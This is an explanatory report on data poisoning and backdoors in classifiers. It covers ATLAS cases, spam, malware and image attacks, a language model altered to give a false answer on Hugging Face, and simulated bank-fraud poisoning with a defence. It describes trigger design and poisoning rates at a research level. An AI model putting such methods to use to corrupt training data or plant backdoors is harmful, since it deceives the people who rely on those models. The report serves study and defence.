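According to MITRE's entry on VirusTotal, in 2020 researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one family of ransomware (malware that locks a victim's files and demands payment). Someone had uploaded many samples in a short time, all with the same compile time and with code that was between 74 and 98% similar. The researchers concluded that the uploader had used a program called metame to turn one file into many mutants, some of which didn't run. According to an early version of the entry, filed as *added VirusTotal case-study*, several vendors still began to classify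 the mutants as ransomware, and the samples poisoned the dataset used to recognise that family.

MITRE labels the case an incident, and the manipulation of the shared data is well documented. The purpose is less clear, because nobody identified the uploader. Someone testing whether metame could hide a file from antivirus products might have left the same traces. Neither version of the entry reports a measured effect on a model's decisions. Any effect was probably to make models flag harmless files, which would not help a criminal who wants a malicious file to go undetected.

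Attackers can also poison data scraped from the web. Publishers often distribute large image or text datasets as lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the contents later. Researchers from Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich and other institutions showed that an attacker can buy expired domains on such a list and replace their contents. MITRE, which records this as an exercise, reports that enough domains were for sale to poison ten popular datasets. Hershkovitz puts the cost of poisoning 0.01% of a dataset at about $60. The researchers also estimated that an attacker who edits Wikipedia just before a scheduled copy of the site could affect at least 6.5% of its English documents, even if moderators later reverse the edits.

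A more recent campaign planted links to pro-Russian websites in Wikipedia, but it has not been confirmed to have poisoned any model. Investigators in France and the United States found over 1,900 links to the websites, known as the Pravda network, in 44 language editions. Hershkovitz writes that the operation "successfully poisons AI training data", citing as evidence that chatbots gave no warning when people asked about the network's content. However, a chatbot can also find such content by searching the web while it answers, so the missing warnings don't establish that training on the content changed any model.

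None of this lets an attacker tamper with a table of bank transfers, because that data does not come from the public web. A more likely route would be data bought from another company, such as credit histories or lists of suspicious accounts. Hershkovitz warns that a compromised data broker could pass the same bad records to many customers, but does not name one that has done so.

### Labellers and insiders

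Some operators pay people to label their records. A dishonest labeller can change the labels but not the features, and usually only for the records they receive. An operator can limit the damage by sending each record to three labellers chosen at random and taking the majority answer. If 5% of labellers work for the attacker, they will form a majority on only about 0.7% of the records. This protection weakens if labellers can choose their own tasks, because the attacker's labellers can all choose the records the attacker wants mislabelled.

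Hershkovitz's memorandum cites research on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, in which 25 to 35% of survey responses looked suspicious or unreliable. Hershkovitz infers from this that 3 to 5% of labellers acting together could significantly alter a model. The 25 to 35% figure mostly reflects carelessness and insincerity, and the 3 to 5% figure is hypothetical, as the memorandum gives no case of a bribed labelling workforce.

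A bank's own fraud investigators also label training data when they decide whether a disputed transfer was fraud. In the earlier example, an investigator who wrongly closed nine well-chosen cases as genuine would have flipped the leaf's prediction. An engineer with access to the training database could also change features or alter the program that prepares the data. Access controls, logs and second reviewers make such tampering harder, and the risk of prison deters an employee who can be identified.

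An intruder who steals an employee's access can do the same. In 2020, Clearview AI, which sells facial recognition to police forces, left a code repository open to anyone who registered an account. An outside researcher found 70,000 video samples and login details for the company's live systems there. MITRE lists this as an incident and says that someone with access to the training data could have made the model misclassify whatever they chose. The entry contains no evidence that anyone did.

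### Outsourced training and downloaded models

An outside trainer controls the whole training process and can deliver a backdoored model that passes the customer's acceptance test. Experiments by Gu and colleagues and a proof by Goldwasser and colleagues show this, but the incidents MITRE lists do not include a supplier who sold a customer a deliberately backdoored model. A supplier would risk its whole business for one fraud, while a single employee or an intruder in its systems would have less to lose.

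Customers may not check carefully for poisoning. In *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), an interview study of 28 organisations, one respondent said their company bought machine learning as a service and expected the provider to make it robust.

Downloaded models carry a similar risk, but the customer may not know who made them. The attacker controls the weights but has to persuade people to use the model. In 2023, researchers at the company Mithril Security altered an open language model so that it gave a false answer to a particular question, and uploaded it to Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models. In 2021, a team led by Microsoft researchers found 54 Android apps whose built-in models were vulnerable to a backdoor, including apps for financial services and for recognising banknotes. MITRE records both cases as exercises.

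Vendors can describe a demonstration as if it were an attack. Researchers at the security company Trend Micro found more than 8,000 private stores of packaged software exposed on the internet. Outsiders could change the contents of about 70% of them, and together the stores held over 1,000 different AI models. On its website, Trend Micro calls the resulting ATLAS entry a case of "a real-world data poisoning attack". MITRE labels the entry an exercise, and the summary describes what an intruder could have done to the models.

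Criminals do use model collections to distribute ordinary malware inside model files. In 2025, the security company ReversingLabs found models on Hugging Face that gave an attacker control of the victim's computer as soon as someone loaded them. This was a confirmed attack, but it did not depend on the model making wrong decisions.

Most fraud models have so far been less exposed to this route, because a bank that trains gradient-boosted trees on its own records doesn't start from a pretrained model. But a bank that downloads a pretrained model for tables, such as TabPFN-2.5 or TabICL, both of which Nassiri and colleagues attacked, also has to trust whoever trained it.

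### No confirmed case at a bank or a logistics firm

No confirmed poisoning of a bank's or a logistics firm's model appears in the first 40 case studies in ATLAS, Hershkovitz's memorandum or Bursztein's account. Of the 40 ATLAS cases, 29 are exercises and 11 are incidents. Only two of the incidents, Tay and VirusTotal, involve poisoned training data, and both date from 2020 or earlier. Invented stories about banks with poisoned models also circulate online as training material and are easy to mistake for real cases.

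Israel's Institute for National Security Studies published the memorandum in April 2026, with support from the country's cyber directorate and defence ministry. It describes poisoning as an operational threat and presents four "real-world" cases. Two are Tay and the Pravda campaign, whose effect has not been measured. The other two are research demonstrations: the work on scraped datasets and Wikipedia, and a 2018 study of a model that recommends doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. In that study, researchers poisoned their own copy of the model and changed the recommended dose for 75% of patients by an average of 93%, but no patient received those doses.

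Hershkovitz's memorandum presents scenarios for logistics and finance in which poisoned models misroute shipments, create bottlenecks in ports or hide tampering by suppliers, and poisoned fraud classifiers approve illicit payments. These are consistent with what poisoning can do in experiments, but the memorandum cites no incident for any of them. Hershkovitz also states that criminal groups now rent out "data poisoning-as-a-service", citing blog posts and research papers on attack methods. The memorandum mentions "several recent poisoning incidents" involving model collections and AI service providers but doesn't identify them.

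Small Wars Journal's *When AI Turns Against the Machine* (2026), an opinion article by a US Army Reserve officer, makes a similar argument about military logistics. It cites a real attack from 2022, in which the Russian military hacking unit Sandworm tripped circuit breakers in Ukraine's power grid. The article extrapolates from this attack to poisoned AI systems that approve defective parts, but it cites no case of such poisoning, so its claims about logistics are hypothetical too.

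### How firms rate the threat

Companies have worried about poisoning for some time. In the interviews for *Adversarial Machine Learning*, ten of the 28 organisations named it, and it was their largest concern among attacks aimed specifically at machine learning. The interviewers suspected that this was partly because the Tay case was well known. All 28 organisations considered the security of their AI systems important, but only six, all of them large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to the problem.

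A later survey of people who build and run such systems, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), found that some evasion and poisoning occurs in practice. Respondents were more concerned about conventional threats, such as stolen access and networks of hijacked computers, and about privacy and ordinary model failures. The questionnaire was anonymous, which probably made people more willing to report incidents but also means nobody can check what they counted as poisoning. The survey cites earlier interviews with 15 practitioners that found only rudimentary attacks.

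### Rare, or unnoticed?

One explanation for the thin record is that criminals have cheaper ways to get what they want. ATLAS offers some support for this. Four of the 11 incidents involve people who fooled a finished system or posed as someone else:

- Two people in China got past a tax office's facial recognition by feeding it false camera images, and collected $77 million with fake invoices.
- A man in the United States put on wigs to match forged driving licences, passed an automated identity check and received at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits.
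- Makers of phishing pages altered company logos by hand to get past image classifiers, although other parts of the detection system still caught the pages.
- A criminal group sold a tool that creates fake identity documents and videos for opening accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges.

With all of these methods, the attacker learns at once whether the attack worked. A poisoner has to wait for the model to be retrained and may never find out why the attack failed. Bribery can also be quicker than poisoning, because an employee with the right access can release a blocked payment the same day, while poisoning might take three months to achieve the same result. ATLAS covers attacks on AI systems, so it can't show how common bribery is.

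The cost argument is weaker for a group that plans thousands of similar frauds, because it can poison the model once and exploit the result repeatedly. This may be why the attackers of Gmail's filter were large spam operations, which send enormous numbers of messages and could create labels by pressing a button. Criminals have repeatedly tried poisoning where labels are that easy to influence.

The other explanation is that poisoning happens but goes unnoticed or unreported. *Adversarial Machine Learning* concluded from interviews that security engineers mostly couldn't detect attacks on machine learning systems. One organisation described ordinary software attacks as a "known unknown" and attacks on its models as an "unknown unknown". Detection may have improved since 2020, but a successful attack on a fraud model looks like an ordinary missed fraud, and every bank has many of those. Investigators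 who trace the money could find the thief without examining the training data.

The documented attacks were also discovered because of their size. McAfee's researchers saw a jump in reports of one ransomware family, and Google saw waves of false "not spam" reports. Nine extra transfers in a bank's database would cause no such jump. Crude, large-scale poisoning is therefore much more likely to enter the public record than small, targeted poisoning, and the scarcity of known cases is weak evidence of how often the small kind occurs.

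The public record also leaves out incidents that victims don't report. A bank that discovered a poisoned model would have reasons to keep quiet, since an announcement could alarm customers and encourage imitators. The anonymous survey suggests such underreporting, because its respondents reported poisoning in practice while the public catalogue has hardly any cases. The gap could also come from respondents who counted failed attempts or accidental contamination.

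On balance, the evidence suggests that criminals attempt poisoning less often than evasion, mainly because evasion makes them money sooner. The evidence isn't enough to estimate how often they attempt poisoning, or to rule out a small number of successful attacks on banks. Reviewing old training data at several banks, starting from frauds that their models wrongly approved, would be a better test than searching again for press reports.

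Governments may weigh the drawbacks of poisoning differently from thieves. Hershkovitz argues that a backdoor suits a state because it can lie dormant for years and take effect in a crisis, when people depend most on the system. A state can also wait for results and doesn't need to make a profit. Yet the Ukrainian example suggests that states, too, may prefer a more direct method when they have one. Sandworm switched off the power through the grid's own management software, without having to poison a model.

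## What has been shown for classifiers of messages, files and images?

Spam filters were an early target for poisoning research because anyone can send them training data. Malware classifiers are harder to poison, since a poisoned program file must still run. Images are the easiest to poison, and results from small image datasets can mislead readers about what an attacker could do to other kinds of data.

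### How word counts exposed spam filters

In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, an open-source filter that people had downloaded over 700,000 times. SpamBayes gives every word a score based on how often it appears in each kind of mail. If *a* is the share of spam messages that contain the word and *b* is the share of legitimate messages that do, the raw score is

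*a*/(*a* + *b*).

The filter adjusts this score for words that were rare in its training data. It then combines the word scores furthest from 0.5, up to 150 of them, into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, it labels a message spam if the score is above 0.9, legitimate if it is 0.15 or less, and "unsure" otherwise.

The attackers could write any text, but all their messages entered the training data as spam. That label was correct, so this was a clean-label attack. They sent messages containing tens of thousands of ordinary words to make legitimate mail look like spam.

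Suppose the training data contain 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "quarterly" appears in 10 of the spam messages and 100 of the legitimate ones. Its raw score is 0.09, which counts as evidence that a message is legitimate. After 101 attack messages containing the word, the score is 0.52, and SpamBayes ignores scores that close to the middle. A rarer word, found in one spam message and ten legitimate ones, also starts at 0.09, but the same attack raises it to 0.91. The attacker has the most influence over words that appear in few honest messages, just as with decision tree leaves that contain few honest records.

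In one experiment, 101 attack messages in a training set of about 10,000 made SpamBayes misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. The researchers filled the messages with the 90,000 most frequent words from online discussion groups. Messages built from an English dictionary did less damage because they lacked slang and common misspellings. The poisoning rate of 1% understates the size of the attack because the messages were so long. When they made up 2% of the training set, they contained over six times as many words as all the other mail combined, so a simple check on message length would probably have caught them.

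Nelson and colleagues also tested a targeted version. A company that wants a competitor's bid to disappear could send the customer spam containing the competitor's name, products and employees. The researchers chose 20 legitimate messages as targets and added 300 attack messages to an inbox of 5,000. When the attacker had guessed 30% of the words in the target, SpamBayes changed its decision on 60% of the targets. (The paper gives the 300 messages as 16% of the inbox, but 300 out of 5,000 is 6%.)

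The spammers who attacked Gmail wanted the opposite, to get spam into the inbox, and they had to control the labels to do it. Both kinds of attack are easier because an email can contain any words in any order and still be valid.

### Correctly labelled poison against one chosen case

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) presents StingRay, a targeted attack for attackers who can't choose labels. To make a malware detector accept a malicious Android app, for example, the attacker copies some of that app's features, such as a request for permission to check the Wi-Fi connection, into a harmless app that already resembles it. The altered app is still harmless, so it should keep the label "benign". The attacker uses a surrogate model to check that the altered app does little damage to other decisions, then makes more such apps until the surrogate accepts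 the malicious one or the budget runs out.

The researchers tested StingRay on four classifiers, assuming the attacker knew everything about the model and its training data. The last column shows how much of its original performance each classifier kept after the attack.

| Classifier | What the attacker altered | Average number of poisoned records | Attack success rate | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
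| Objects in photographs | Pixels, within a limit | 16 | 70% | 97% |
| Android malware | Features of harmless apps | 77 | 50% | 99% |
| Software flaws that criminals will exploit | Tweets about other flaws | 7 | 6% | 100% |
| Organisations that will suffer a data breach | Blacklist records of other organisations | 18 | 34% | 98% |

The malware detector's training set had about 85,000 apps, so 77 poisoned apps make up roughly 0.09% of it. Most of the failed attacks on the detector had reached their limit of 425 apps. The image classifier lost performance because other pictures that resembled the target changed class along with it.

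Attacks succeeded least often on the two systems where the attacker controlled the least. The attacker could post tweets about a software flaw, as anyone can, but couldn't edit the official vulnerability databases that the exploit predictor also used. In the data breach tests, an attacker who could influence only a few features succeeded in 5% of attempts, while one who could influence more succeeded in 63%.

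The malware detector gives a cleaner comparison because the data and the model stayed the same. The success rate fell from 50% to 32% when the attacker could change only the features in an app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components. It fell much further when some features were secret, to 12% for an attacker who knew 60% of the features and 3% for one who knew 20%. In both of the secret-feature cases, the attack had appeared to work more than three-quarters of the time on the attacker's own model, so a real attacker would have greatly overestimated its success.

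Suciu and colleagues also tested whether their poisoned apps would be labelled benign, as the attack required. They submitted 19,632 of them to VirusTotal, the service whose antivirus labels the original dataset had used. They set aside 7,785 because antivirus products now flagged apps that the dataset listed as benign. Of the remaining 11,847, 89% passed as benign. Labelling would therefore stop some of an attacker's poisoned apps, but most would still get the benign label.

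### Backdoors in files that must still run

StingRay has to be repeated for every malicious app, whereas a backdoor would let an attacker reuse one trigger on many files. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) studied how to plant a backdoor without controlling any labels. The attacker adds the trigger to harmless programs, which security companies collect through a file-sharing service, and later adds the same trigger to malware.

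To choose the trigger, the researchers used SHAP, a method that divides a model's score into contributions from individual features. In one strategy, the attacker picks the most influential features and gives them values that point to neither class. This works well but produces combinations that hardly any real file has. In a second strategy, the attacker starts with a value typical of harmless programs, keeps only the programs that have it, picks the next value from those, and repeats the process. Hundreds or thousands of real programs may contain the finished trigger, which makes the poison harder to spot. These programs don't weaken the backdoor, because they are harmless and already carry the label the attacker wants.

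The main tests used EMBER, a public dataset of Windows programs with 600,000 labelled training files, half of them malicious, and 2,351 features. In the first tests, the attacker could set any feature to any value found in harmless files and did not have to build a file with those values. With a trigger of eight features and 6,000 poisoned files (1%), a LightGBM model accepted 97% of the triggered malware it had previously caught. With 1,500 poisoned files (0.25%), it accepted 69%, but a trigger of 16 features raised this to 97.5%. Accuracy on files without the trigger and the rate of false alarms on harmless files each changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average.

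A neural network was harder to attack and needed larger triggers. With a 16-feature trigger, adding poisoned files lowered the attack's success rate, from 79% with 3,000 files to 46% with 12,000.

These figures describe changes to rows in a table, and most of the changes would be very hard to make in a real program. EMBER produces 2,316 of its features by hashing, a calculation that scrambles details such as the text inside a file into a fixed set of numbers. An attacker can't easily work backwards from a desired number to a file that has it. Some of the other 35 features depend on each other. For example, adding a writable section to a program also increases its total number of sections. This left 17 features the researchers could set independently, including the file's size, its timestamp and the number of web addresses in it.

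Limiting the attacker to editable features made the attack much less effective. The first strategy succeeded on over 99.9% of triggered malware with 16 freely chosen features and 1% poison. With the 17 editable features, it succeeded on 44% in one set of runs and 55% in another where the attacker could only query the model. The second, better-hidden strategy dropped from 99.9% to 17%. Severi and colleagues describe the attack as only slightly less effective under these limits, which is hard to reconcile with their figures. They did find that doubling the poison to 2% brought the results for LightGBM close to those of the unrestricted attack at 1%.

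The files also have to work after the trigger is added. The researchers tried to add the LightGBM trigger to 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs and ran the results in a sandbox, an isolated environment that records what a program does. They marked 75 of the harmless programs, all of which still passed as harmless. Most failures occurred because a file was already larger than the trigger required. Before the change, the sandbox had recognised 93 of the 100 malicious programs as malicious, but only 47 took the trigger and still behaved maliciously.

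If evasion and survival were independent, with a success rate of 44% and a survival rate of 47%, about one malicious program in five would both work and get past the classifier. This estimate assumes the attacker uses existing malware. The researchers point out that an attacker who writes new malware can design it to fit the trigger.

The method also worked on other kinds of file, again using only features that an attacker can edit. In a test on 10,000 PDF documents with a poisoning rate of 1.5%, the classifier let through an average of 79% of malicious files containing the trigger, although results varied widely at lower rates. In a test on Android apps, the attacker could only add hardware requirements and permissions to the manifest. At a poisoning rate of 2%, the classifier let through 57% of malicious apps containing the trigger, and its accuracy on apps without the trigger fell by no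 more than 0.03%.

A poisoning rate of 1% may be harder to reach at a security company than in these tests. According to the paper, good commercial classifiers need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, and 1% of ten million is 100,000. That many similar files could attract attention, as the flood on VirusTotal did. However, the researchers did not vary the size of the EMBER training set, so an attack on a larger one might not need more poisoned files.

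### Fewer poisoned files, and a correction

In *Jigsaw Puzzle*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022) reduced the amount of poison by making the backdoor more selective. They argued that malware authors have little reason to protect other people's malware. The trigger is meant to work only together with features that one family of malware already shares. As in the earlier study, the attacker poisons the training data with harmless apps that keep their correct labels.

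The researchers used 149,534 Android apps, about a tenth of them malicious, and poisoned 0.1% of the training set, or roughly 100 apps. They tested ten malware families separately. The classifier accepted between 74 and 98% of triggered malware from the chosen family. It also accepted between 9 and 66% of triggered malware from other families, so the attack was far from perfectly selective. Performance on clean apps hardly changed. When the attacker had only a tenth of the training data to design the trigger, the attack succeeded 95, 75 and 49% of the time in three of the families.

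This supports the earlier finding that correctly labelled files are enough to plant a backdoor in a malware classifier, and it means that less poison may be needed. The figures again come from setting features directly. To put the trigger into real apps, the researchers transplanted working code from harmless apps, which tended to add features the attacker hadn't chosen. They report that the attack still worked but was slightly easier to detect. They also split the apps at random instead of by date, to keep changes in malware from affecting the results, but a criminal would need the trigger to work on malware written after the classifier was trained.

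Yang and colleagues also showed that the earlier backdoors were easier to find than they had seemed. Severi and colleagues had tested their better-hidden trigger against methods that look for unusual training records, and none reliably removed the poison. Yang and colleagues instead used MNTD, a detector that examines the finished model. Given one backdoored and one clean model, it rated the backdoored one as more suspicious about 92% of the time. This test used a poisoning rate of 4%, and a backdoor planted with 1% might be harder to detect.

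### Digits, clothes and a white square

Far simpler experiments produce much higher success rates. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusaqer (2026) compared two attacks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. They trained three kinds of model on 8,000 images from each collection and tested them on 2,000. The models were logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The poisoning rates were 5, 10 and 20%.

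The first attack gave randomly chosen images a random wrong label. This noticeably lowered the accuracy of the two linear models. On the digits, logistic regression's accuracy fell from 90.1% to 83.0% at the highest poisoning rate. On the clothes, the SVM lost 6.6 percentage points at a rate of 10%, but only 6.0 at 20%. The random forest never lost more than 0.75 points.

In the second attack, they put a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the bottom right corner of some training images and changed the labels of those images to class 0. The models then assigned between 96.67% and 100% of test images with the square to that class. Clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points, and usually by less than one, because the models could associate the false labels with the square. The random forest had been least affected by the wrong labels and was the most accurate model on clean images, yet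 its backdoor worked on at least 99.2% of images with the square. Choosing a model for its accuracy, or for its resistance to random label errors, would therefore not have protected its owner from this attack.

Khan and Abusaqer present their study as a compact baseline and note that the trigger is simple and visible. They used a single random seed, so small differences between models or rates may be due to chance. Their lowest poisoning rate, 5%, is 50 times the rate in *Jigsaw Puzzle*, so the experiment provides little evidence about how few poisoned images would have been enough.

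### Why image benchmarks make the attack look easy

An attacker can add a white square to the corner of a picture by changing nine pixels, which leaves the other pixels unchanged and the picture valid. In a Windows program, by contrast, the attacker may be unable to set a feature, may change a second feature by accident, or may break the program.

The square is also an unusually strong signal. Handwritten digits sit in the middle of the image, so the corner is normally black, and almost no clean image shows the square with a different label. The two linear models rescaled every pixel by its standard deviation, which strengthens the signal further. If a corner pixel is white in 5% of the training images and black in the rest, rescaling puts the white value about 4.4 standard deviations above the average, and the square has nine such pixels. The square looks the same in every image, which makes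 the rule even easier to learn, whereas transplanted code can bring different side effects.

The attacks also differ in who assigns the labels. Khan and Abusaqer assigned class 0 to pictures that plainly showed something else. For malware, antivirus products assign the labels, and about one in nine of the apps that Suciu and colleagues checked did not get the label the attack needed.

The StingRay experiments partly test this explanation, because they limited the attacker in similar ways for images and apps. Hiding the outer part of every image from the attacker left the success rate at 63% or higher, compared with 70% with full knowledge. Restricting which pixels the attacker could change didn't lower the rate. Against the malware detector, hiding features cut the success rate from 50% to 12% or less, and letting the attacker edit only the app's manifest cut it to 32%. The two classifiers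 also differed in other ways, including the type of model, so these limits may not explain the whole gap.

High success rates on images are therefore a poor guide to how well attacks work on files, or on any other records that have to satisfy outside rules. Such attacks are still worth taking seriously, since a restricted attacker can often compensate with more poisoned data. A criminal may also need only a few files to get through, so even a success rate of 44% could be enough.

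## Can fraudsters teach a bank's detector to accept their transfers?

A bank fraudster controls even less of the training data than a malware author does. The bank calculates most of a transfer's features from the customer's history, and it also assigns the label. But a bank that retrains its detector on recent transfers may treat each one as genuine until somebody reports it, so a fraud that gets through can enter the training data labelled as genuine. Researchers in Milan used real bank data to simulate fraudsters who exploit this, and the simulated thefts were large. It is much less clear how much of the money came from poisoning, because a fraud has to evade the current model before it can poison the next one.

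### How an accepted fraud changes the next model

A fraudster takes over a customer's account, studies the customer's past transfers and makes one that resembles them. If the detector approves it and nobody complains, the bank stores it as genuine. The detector's next version learns from it and may then approve a somewhat larger fraud, which the bank also stores as genuine.

Suppose that a decision tree judges transfers to new recipients only by their amount. In the training data, the largest genuine transfer of this kind was €900 and the smallest fraud was €1,300. Many tree-building programs put a split halfway between two neighbouring values, so the tree approves transfers of up to €1,100. A fraudster steals €1,100, the bank records the transfer as genuine, and the next tree approves up to €1,200. If the fraudster always takes the largest amount allowed, the limit in euros after *n* retrainings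 is

1,300 − 200/2ⁿ.

The limit rises to €1,250 and then €1,275, but the known fraud at €1,300 keeps it from going any higher. The fraudster steals €4,825 in four transfers. Four transfers of €1,100 would have brought in €4,400 against a detector that never changed, so poisoning added only €425.

This attacker can only add poisoned records among transfers that the detector already approves, because a blocked transfer never gets the label "legitimate". The attacker who flipped a leaf with nine records did not have this restriction and could place records with that label among transfers that the bank was blocking.

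Logistic regression is easier to shift from that side. Each record changes the model's weights in proportion to the difference between its score and its label. A genuine transfer that scores 0.02 hardly changes them. A fraud that the bank approved at 0.79 and stored as genuine has about 40 times as much effect, although many honest records also affect the weights.

An accepted fraud also changes the customer's profile, because detectors compare each transfer with the customer's earlier ones. If a customer made nine transfers of €200 in the past month, a fraudulent transfer of €1,100 raises the average to €290, and the next large transfer looks slightly less unusual. This happens without retraining the detector, so it counts as evasion.

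### Simulated thefts from an Italian bank

In *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), Paladini, Monti and colleagues tested the full attack cycle on transfers from an Italian bank. They had 583,920 transfers from 2012 and 2013 and another 470,950 from 2014 and 2015, all of which experts had checked by hand and found legitimate. A third set of 627 transfers contained real frauds, but too few to train on, so the researchers added synthetic frauds to each of the two large datasets until about 1% of its transfers were fraudulent.

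They used the newer dataset to build six detectors. Five were standard models: logistic regression, a linear SVM, a small neural network, a random forest and XGBoost. The sixth, which they call an active-learning system, combined the random forest with a second model that detects unusual records. Each detector was retrained every week or every two weeks, with more weight on recent transfers. This weighting helps an attacker whose poisoned transfers are recent, since yesterday's transfer counted more than twice as much as one from five months earlier.

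The simulated attacker controlled the accounts of 30 customers for two months. The attacker could choose the number, timing and amounts of transfers, but could not set the labels or the features that the bank calculates from past transfers. Before making a fraudulent transfer, the attacker tested it on a surrogate model and reduced the amount if the surrogate flagged it. After each retraining, the attacker tried to take more.

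The researchers tested attackers with three levels of knowledge. With full knowledge, the attacker's surrogate was an exact copy of the detector. With partial knowledge, the attacker knew the detector's features and retraining schedule but not the model or its training data. With no knowledge, the attacker didn't know the features or schedule either, but could still see the victims' past transfers. The attackers with partial or no knowledge trained their surrogates on the older dataset from the same bank.

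Paladini and colleagues also varied how greedy the attacker was and averaged three simulations for each combination. The table gives the range of results for detectors that retrained every two weeks. "Limited knowledge" covers attackers with partial or no knowledge.

| Detector | Victims' accounts blocked, limited knowledge | Amount stolen, limited knowledge | Amount stolen, full knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
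| Random forest | 84–91% | €42,000–105,000 | €265,000–347,000 |
| Active learning | 83–90% | €47,000–63,000 | €213,000–328,000 |
| XGBoost | 62–77% | €117,000–265,000 | €363,000–468,000 |
| Neural network | 54–80% | €218,000–310,000 | €461,000–555,000 |
| Linear SVM | 57–67% | €187,000–350,000 | €836,000–1,029,000 |
| Logistic regression | 53–70% | €188,000–388,000 | €362,000–871,000 |

Paladini and colleagues say in their summary that the detectors caught the less informed attackers in 55% to 91% of cases, although their lowest result is 53%. A case counts as caught if the bank blocked the victim's account at some point, even if several thefts had already succeeded. The average amount stolen ranged from €41,995 to €388,342. Attackers with partial knowledge did not consistently do better than those with none. No detector caught the attacker with full knowledge, who could test every fraud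 on an exact copy of the detector before sending it.

In the simulations with limited knowledge, the poison consisted of about 55 to 114 accepted frauds per simulation, or only 0.011% to 0.024% of all transfers.

### What happens when customers complain

The attacker needs real bank data to train a surrogate, and Paladini and colleagues concede that this is hard to get because banks don't publish it. In their simulations, the data came from the bank under attack. A surrogate trained on another bank's customers would probably be less accurate, which they name as a limitation.

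Controlling the accounts is more realistic, since criminals already use malware to watch customers and send transfers in their name. But the attacker has to keep that access for weeks, while an ordinary thief needs it only long enough to take the money.

The least realistic assumption is that only the detector can protect a victim. No customer in the simulations complains, so an undetected fraud stays labelled as legitimate for the full two months. In the most profitable attack with limited knowledge, the 30 victims lost almost €13,000 each on average, and many people would notice a loss of that size.

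Data from a real card-fraud system suggest that many frauds are discovered sooner. According to *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022), the operator blocked only 1% of defrauded cards within an hour of the first fraud and 30% within a day, but a large majority within a week to ten days. Customers may take more or less time to notice a fraudulent bank transfer.

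Some labels take much longer to correct. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that a transaction that raised no alert gets its true label only if the customer reports it, and some customers rarely check their statements. Online shops often rely on chargebacks for labels, in which the cardholder's bank takes the money back from the shop. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) explains that a chargeback comes only after the cardholder notices the fraud and disputes the payment. Operational problems can add to the delay. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) estimates that six months or more can pass between the first sign of a problem and its confirmation.

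How much a late complaint contributes to poisoning depends on how often the bank retrains. If a complaint arrives *d* days after the fraud and the bank retrains every *R* days, the false label enters the training of *d*/*R* models on average. With a complaint after seven days and retraining every two weeks, the average is half a model, so about half of such frauds never enter training with the wrong label. With a delay of 180 days, each false label affects about 13 models. Weekly retraining doubles both averages, so a bank that retrains more often to keep up with new frauds also trains more models on labels that customers have not yet corrected. The bank could wait for most complaints to arrive before using a transfer for training, but the model would then learn about new frauds later.

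A complaint can also make the detector stricter than it was before the attack. In the tree example, if the first victim reports the €1,100 theft, the smallest known fraud becomes €1,100 instead of €1,300, and the next tree approves transfers only up to €1,000. This requires the bank to correct the old record. If the customer disputes only the latest and largest transfer, the smaller frauds before it may stay in the data as genuine.

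If most customers complain within ten days, few accounts would stay useful to the attacker for more than one or two retrainings. The growth in theft over two months is therefore probably an upper estimate, except for customers who do not check their accounts or whose devices have malware that hides the transfers.

### How much of the theft came from poisoning?

The amounts stolen reflect three effects: the attacker evaded the current detector, accepted frauds shifted the victims' profiles, and retraining changed the detector. An experimenter could isolate the third effect by running the same attack against a detector that retrains on the same schedule but without the attacker's frauds. Paladini and colleagues report no such comparison, so their results cannot show how much less the attacker would have stolen if the bank had kept the frauds out of its training data.

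Several details suggest that the attackers succeeded mostly through evasion rather than poisoning. In ordinary tests, the six detectors caught between 90% and 94% of frauds, but they caught only 17% to 51% of those submitted by attackers with limited knowledge. These attackers had discarded about nine out of ten candidate frauds because the surrogate rejected them. This filtering helped from the first transfer, before any poison had entered the training data.

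The amount stolen per week rose by 21% to 128% on average, but the detector may not have become more permissive. The attacker planned to raise the amounts and the number of transfers after each successful round, so the total could have grown against an unchanged detector as long as the early frauds were well below the limit.

The researchers also found no substantial difference overall between retraining weekly and retraining every two weeks. If poisoning had driven the thefts, weekly retraining should usually have led to larger losses, because the loop could run twice as often. The clearest exception was the neural network facing an attacker with full knowledge, which lost at most €555,000 when retrained every two weeks and between €729,000 and €914,000 when retrained weekly. Even this increase may not come from poisoning, since the weekly schedule also gave the attacker more rounds.

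The small number of accepted frauds is another reason for doubt. The XGBoost detector had 32 trees with at most four leaves each and was initially trained on over 300,000 records. Around 100 mislabelled frauds would have little influence on a leaf that holds tens of thousands of records, though they could have more effect on a much smaller one.

In *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), one of whom works at the payment company Worldline, doubt that poisoning is practical. They argue that production systems handle so many transactions that even many fraudsters working together would find it "incredibly complex" to inject enough to affect training, and they consider evasion the greater danger. They offer no experiment to support this, and the total number of transactions doesn't settle the question, because an attacker may only need to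 outnumber a few honest records of one kind. But their argument fits the retraining loop fairly well, since the attacker can't freely choose where the poisoned records end up in the training data.

### Training on artificial frauds

Paladini and colleagues also tested a defence, which creates artificial frauds and adds them to the training data with the correct label. At each retraining, the bank

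1. trains a provisional detector;
2. picks genuine transfers at random and changes details that a thief would find hard to imitate, such as the recipient and the internet address, while keeping the amount and time;
3. keeps the altered transfers that the provisional detector wrongly approves;
4. puts them in the training data as frauds, in place of the originals, and trains the final detector.

The defence assumes that the bank starts with clean data and knows roughly how such an attack works. It worked best with XGBoost, where it reduced theft by attackers with limited knowledge by 98% to 100%. The reduction was 72% to 100% for the random forest, 68% to 99.5% for the SVM, and 45% to 92% for logistic regression and the neural network.

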